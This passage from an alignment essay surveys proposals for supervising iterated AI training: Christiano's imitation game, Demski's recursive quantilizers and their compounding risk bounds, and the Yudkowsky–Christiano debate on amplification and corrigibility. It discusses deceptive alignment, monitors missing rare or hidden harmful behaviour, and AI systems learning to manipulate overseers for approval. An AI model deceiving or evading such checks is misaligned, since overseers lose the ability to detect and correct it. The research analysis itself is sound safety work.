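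Such errors would usually produce incompetence, such as a robot that veers off course, but taking over the world requires competence. The objection is more worrying when combined with deceptive alignment, in which training produces a network with a goal-directed part that imitates people only until deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training update. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the human-like output every time. They write that "A rock could do that", so training should gradually remove the part. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if different parts share the same weights. Pure imitation would therefore become dangerous only if training went wrong in a particular way, whereas an optimiser could be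 dangerous without a hidden goal, because it already searches for whatever scores highest.

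## Proposals that rely on a check other than closeness to the base model

Some proposals for running the loop safely use a check other than distance from the base model. They come mainly from Christiano and from researchers at MIRI, who had in mind systems much more capable than their human supervisors. The case for these proposals rests more on argument than experiment.

### An imitation game against a live person

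If a person stacks blocks in three seconds and a robot needs ten, the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person stack the blocks slowly or, more generally, look for a way of doing the task that the machine can copy.

He sets this up as a game. The person must always do the task properly and, within that limit, tries to pass for the generator. The generator gets no instructions about the task and learns only to pass for the person. A judge, another AI system, learns to tell their outputs apart. If the robot knocks the blocks over, the judge identifies it at once, because the person never does that. The robot can pass only by succeeding in a way the person also uses.

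Researchers already do something like this informally. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that they tend to demonstrate tasks their systems can do, using methods their systems can copy.

The game becomes a check on drift when the developer also rejects outputs that look machine-made. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of outputs from the generator p and from people. The most accurate estimate of the chance that the generator wrote output x is

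$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+h(x)}.$$

Rejecting every output for which this estimate exceeds 90% removes outputs with a density ratio above 9. Suppose the shop's generator makes the false claim about the van in 20% of its replies, and staff make it in 2% of theirs. The estimate is then 91%, so the judge rejects the claim, but it accepts the honest delivery date, which has a ratio of 2. If staff replace each rejected reply with their own, the false claim's share falls to 0.4%, and no reply can be more than ten times as common as it is among staff. This cap doesn't loosen with further rounds, because the judge compares the latest generator with people, not with its predecessor or with p_0.

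The comparison continues after training. The generator usually acts immediately, but sometimes it pauses first, either at random or because another system flags a possible mistake. A person then studies the situation without seeing the generator's choice and decides what to do. The judge sees both decisions and predicts which one is the person's. It scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the generator gets the opposite score.

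This helps most in new situations, such as the passport in the parcel, because somebody decides what to do about the passport, whereas a fixed anchor can only extrapolate from its archive. But if the system checks one decision in 1,000 at random, a generator that mishandles every passport will do so about 1,000 times before a check catches it. Training encourages the generator to act as if every decision would be checked, but that may not carry over to a situation it has never encountered.

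The game limits what the machine can learn to do. Arbital gives the example of a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl. Both can move, but neither can match the other's way of moving, so the game can't teach the machine to move at all. It also couldn't produce AlphaGo Zero, because no professional could play at that level while trying to pass for the program. Christiano proposes giving the person AI assistants to address this, though he is unsure how often it would work. The machine would then be compared with a person using earlier generators, which may themselves have drifted from human-like behavior.

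The protection also depends on what the judge can detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes this objection to any imitation that merely passes inspection. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory transmit mobile-phone signals. A judge that looks only at how the program solves the cube will accept it. He argues that the judge would have to be at least as capable as the generator to catch every such addition, and that the developer would need some reason to trust the judge.

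Rare behaviour causes a milder version of the same problem. If the generator is indistinguishable from a person except in one of every 1,000 tries, when it does something no person would do, even a perfect judge guesses correctly only 50.05% of the time. The game therefore puts very little pressure on the generator to stop.

A filter that needs fewer resources would discard answers unlike those the judge has seen before. One researcher suggested, without a detailed design in mind, combining a sceptical person who throws out anything they don't understand with a model that imitates this person and also throws out anything outside its training distribution. If the judge never changes, the filter applies a fixed pass/fail test, so exact selection would level off after one round. If the developer keeps retraining the judge on the latest outputs, the generator's new behaviour soon counts as familiar.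 The filter would also reject AlphaGo's move 37, and it would accept the false claim about the van because that kind of reply is familiar.

### Recursive quantilizers and the sum of the risks

A quantilizer needs a safe reference distribution and a score. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski proposes letting the system improve both. Each round selects among question-answering systems instead of single replies. People supply the first distribution over these systems and the first scoring method. After quantilizing and distillation, the next round uses two systems drawn from the distilled model, one to provide a safe distribution and the other to provide a score.

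Demski hopes that later systems will interpret people's feedback better than the first score does. The first score might count only explicit ratings, for example, while a later one could also use written comments.

He also states the main problem with the idea. If the reference distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is c/q after one round and grows by a factor of 1/q with each further round. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 100% after six rounds.

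The bound might not worsen like this if each round also made the systems better at recognising catastrophes. A comment under the post proposes stopping rules based on this idea. The loop should continue only if the next system is better than all earlier ones, perhaps on several measures at once, and has a much lower chance of catastrophe. The comment suggests requiring the risk to halve, but doesn't work out how the risks add up.

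The sum is easy to do. If the first round's risk is r and every later round has half the risk of the one before, the total over k rounds is at most

$$r+\frac r2+\frac r4+\dots+\frac{r}{2^{k-1}} = 2r\left(1-\frac{1}{2^k}\right) < 2r.$$

So the total stays below twice the first round's risk, even if the loop never stops. This bound holds even if the rounds aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

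The table starts from a first-round risk of 0.1%. In the last row, each round also carries a risk of 0.01% that the systems can't detect.

| Risk in each later round | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous round's | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 10% lower than the previous round's | 0.41% | 0.65% | 0.99% |
| Unchanged | 0.50% | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| Half the previous round's, plus 0.01% undetected | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.70% |

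Cutting the risk by any fixed proportion each round keeps the total over all rounds finite, but risks that fell every round and levelled off at 0.05% would still add up without limit.

The last row shows how much the rule depends on each system judging its successor correctly. The rule halves only the risk that the systems can see, so the risk they can't see eventually makes up most of the total. Testing is little help, because after ten halvings the risk in the next round should be about one in a million, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a catastrophe.

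The undetected risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because selection favours candidates that look safer than they are. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a flaw that the current system mistakes for an improvement. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then choose a flawed candidate one time in ten. That candidate helps to choose the next score, which may favour the same flaw more strongly. Drawing the two systems independently prevents a system from scoring itself, but it doesn't help if both miss the same flaw. The comment acknowledges that "One bad risk evaluation in the chain can itself become a catastrophe."

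Demski also worries that, even in the first round, a system that fits people's feedback well and has the right values may be very rare in the starting distribution, while coherent systems with the wrong values may be more common. Suppose one system in a million is good enough and ten in a million are catastrophic. Finding a good one requires a q of about one in a million. The bound c/q is then 10, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

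One possible repair is to choose candidates close to the current system, so that catastrophic changes only have to be rare among small modifications. The reference point then changes with each new system. Closeness is also hard to define, because a candidate could give almost the same answers as its predecessor but recommend a successor with the opposite values. The measure would have to compare the successors each system would recommend, then the successors of those, and each further step makes suitable candidates harder to find. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

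### Feedback at high levels of abstraction

Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, raised a different objection: the scheme seems to need good human feedback at arbitrarily high levels of abstraction. In the shop, an overseer can easily say that a reply was dishonest. One level up, she might say the score gives too much weight to customers' immediate satisfaction. Above that, she would have to judge a method for designing scores, and then a method for improving such methods. Shah thinks people reasoning at these levels often miss what would be obvious in a concrete case.

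Demski agrees that this is a significant barrier. He replies that the system should be able to use feedback at any level but needn't receive it at every level. For example, it might learn from ordinary replies what manipulation looks like, and recognise the same pattern in a proposed scoring method. Shah asked what the higher levels were for if nobody could give feedback on them, and whether Demski would accept a version that stopped at level five if people couldn't manage level six.

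Demski's answer was that people might fail at level six only because they can't keep that many levels in mind. In that case, the system should work out what feedback they would give with a better memory. This seems a reasonable aim, but it weakens the check, because nobody can compare the system's answer with what a person with a better memory would have said. A system that guesses wrongly may treat its guess as human judgement.

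Shah prefers a less ambitious rule, under which the AI may act freely only in situations on a list and falls back on a safe policy everywhere else. People would extend the list over time. An overcautious list would make the system less useful, which developers would notice and could correct. The rule still requires the system to recognise when a situation is not on the list.

### Iterated amplification: asking a property to survive

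In iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and giving those to copies of the current model. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model, so they can take on harder questions. None of these models has to resemble any one person.

If the starting model imitates one person, and that person always consults ten copies of the current model, perfect distillation makes the next model equivalent to a group of 11 people. After two rounds the group has 111 people, and after six it has about 1.1 million. Nobody expects such a group to answer as one of its members would, so a large KL divergence from an individual is no longer a sign of failure.

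Christiano instead wants each round to preserve corrigibility, meaning that the system is willing to let people correct it and helps them do so. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written by Alex Zhu, describes the goal as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether the system is aligned and cautious enough. Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ.

He thinks corrigibility can repair itself. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he argues that an ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a distorted version of the overseer's preferences would persist or drift further in later agents. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it understands them imperfectly.

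The total error depends heavily on how much of it each round passes on to the next. Suppose each round adds one unit of new error. If half of the old error survives each round, the total never exceeds two units. If all of it survives, fifty rounds produce fifty units. If each round enlarges the old error by 10%, fifty rounds produce more than 1,100. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect old errors to shrink, but it doesn't cover how much they shrink, or what happens if the error is in the system's willingness to accept correction.

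*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the idea as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and fix them. On this reading, corrigibility stops the system from interfering with the fixes, but engineers still have to find the problems.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

In 2018, Yudkowsky published a long criticism of iterated amplification, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. The person doesn't understand the conversation, so their good intentions don't affect what they write.

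Yudkowsky's test case is a huge number of assistants that each work for only a day, long enough to learn algebra. He asks whether together they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that takes a good understanding of calculus. If they did it by passing around symbols that none of them understood, he argues, they would be running somebody else's program, and they couldn't use their values to judge whether it was doing good or harm.

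Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can make good enough copies of people. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and he finds this possibility exciting. But imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than to play so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A machine able to imitate people that well might already be dangerous, and Yudkowsky doesn't know how quickly safety declines as copies become less exact.

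Christiano replies that he isn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thinks systems become misaligned when a process inside them optimises for the wrong thing. He would start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. A poor copy might then make many mistakes without working against anyone. He accepts that well-meaning agents can still together carry out a harmful optimisation, and thinks experiments should settle how much difficult work people can safely divide up.

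Christiano doesn't rely on exact imitation either. The person and their assistants together should be more capable than the model they are training, so they can inspect its reasoning and search for inputs that would make it behave badly. He says he would mostly give up on the approach if either this kind of oversight or reliable worst-case behaviour proved impossible.

Another researcher objected that this step could fail even if the amplified overseer is good at finding dangerous behaviour on average, over many possible models. It could still miss the danger in the one model that it is about to train as its successor. Christiano answered that the overseer would repeat the check many times, and that the developer would choose the test cases to make average performance meaningful. But repetition helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Recursive quantilizers have the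 same weakness when each system has to estimate its successor's risk.

Protecting the people in the group also conflicts with letting them understand the work. A misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one member, who could pass it on to others. If each of 1.1 million people had an independent one-in-a-million chance of seeing such a message, the chance that at least one did would be about two in three. Some versions of the scheme therefore limit each person to very short messages. But this makes people more likely to follow rules without understanding the whole, which is Yudkowsky's original complaint.

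In a later exchange about Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky questioned whether training could produce lasting corrigibility. He compared it to training a superintelligence to believe that 51 is a prime number. Such a mind might be possible, but almost everything else it learned would count against the belief. Christiano said that he needed only a system that stayed well clear of irreversible harm, and that this should be easier to learn than an exact copy of human judgement. He put the chance that alignment methods would scale up without constant new work at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below one in ten.

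More recent work tries to specify corrigibility directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) reports that no goals in the existing literature are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one, using the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up.

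### From imitation back to approval

In early descriptions of iterated amplification, the new model imitates the overseer, meaning the person and their assistants. Christiano came to prefer training the model to produce answers the overseer approves of, because the overseer grows with every round and a model of limited size eventually can't reproduce the overseer's answers. The closest imitation may then be to copy only the overseer's failures, as with the robot and the blocks. An overseer giving approval can instead reward a cruder answer that works, even one the overseer would never have written.

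Wei Dai, another researcher in these discussions, proposed keeping imitation and having the overseer simplify its own answers, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could raise the difficulty gradually and lower it when the model stopped learning. This is close to the imitation game, in which the person looks for a method that the machine can copy.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for imitation because its ideal result is at least known. Perfect imitation would produce a very large group of people consulting one another, which researchers can reason about. A system that perfectly sought approval would give whatever answers most impress the overseer, and nobody knows what those would be. Yudkowsky expected that a system much smarter than its judges would by default learn to manipulate them if it were trained to win their approval.

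Christiano acknowledged that a model might exploit flaws in its overseer. He suggested two partial protections, the imitation game and a KL penalty that keeps the model near an attempted imitation of the overseer. He called both tricky, and thought developers would have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway, since the overseer will itself search for high-scoring answers. The penalty would also protect less here than the fixed anchor did in Diplomacy, because the model being imitated changes every time the overseer gains better assistants.
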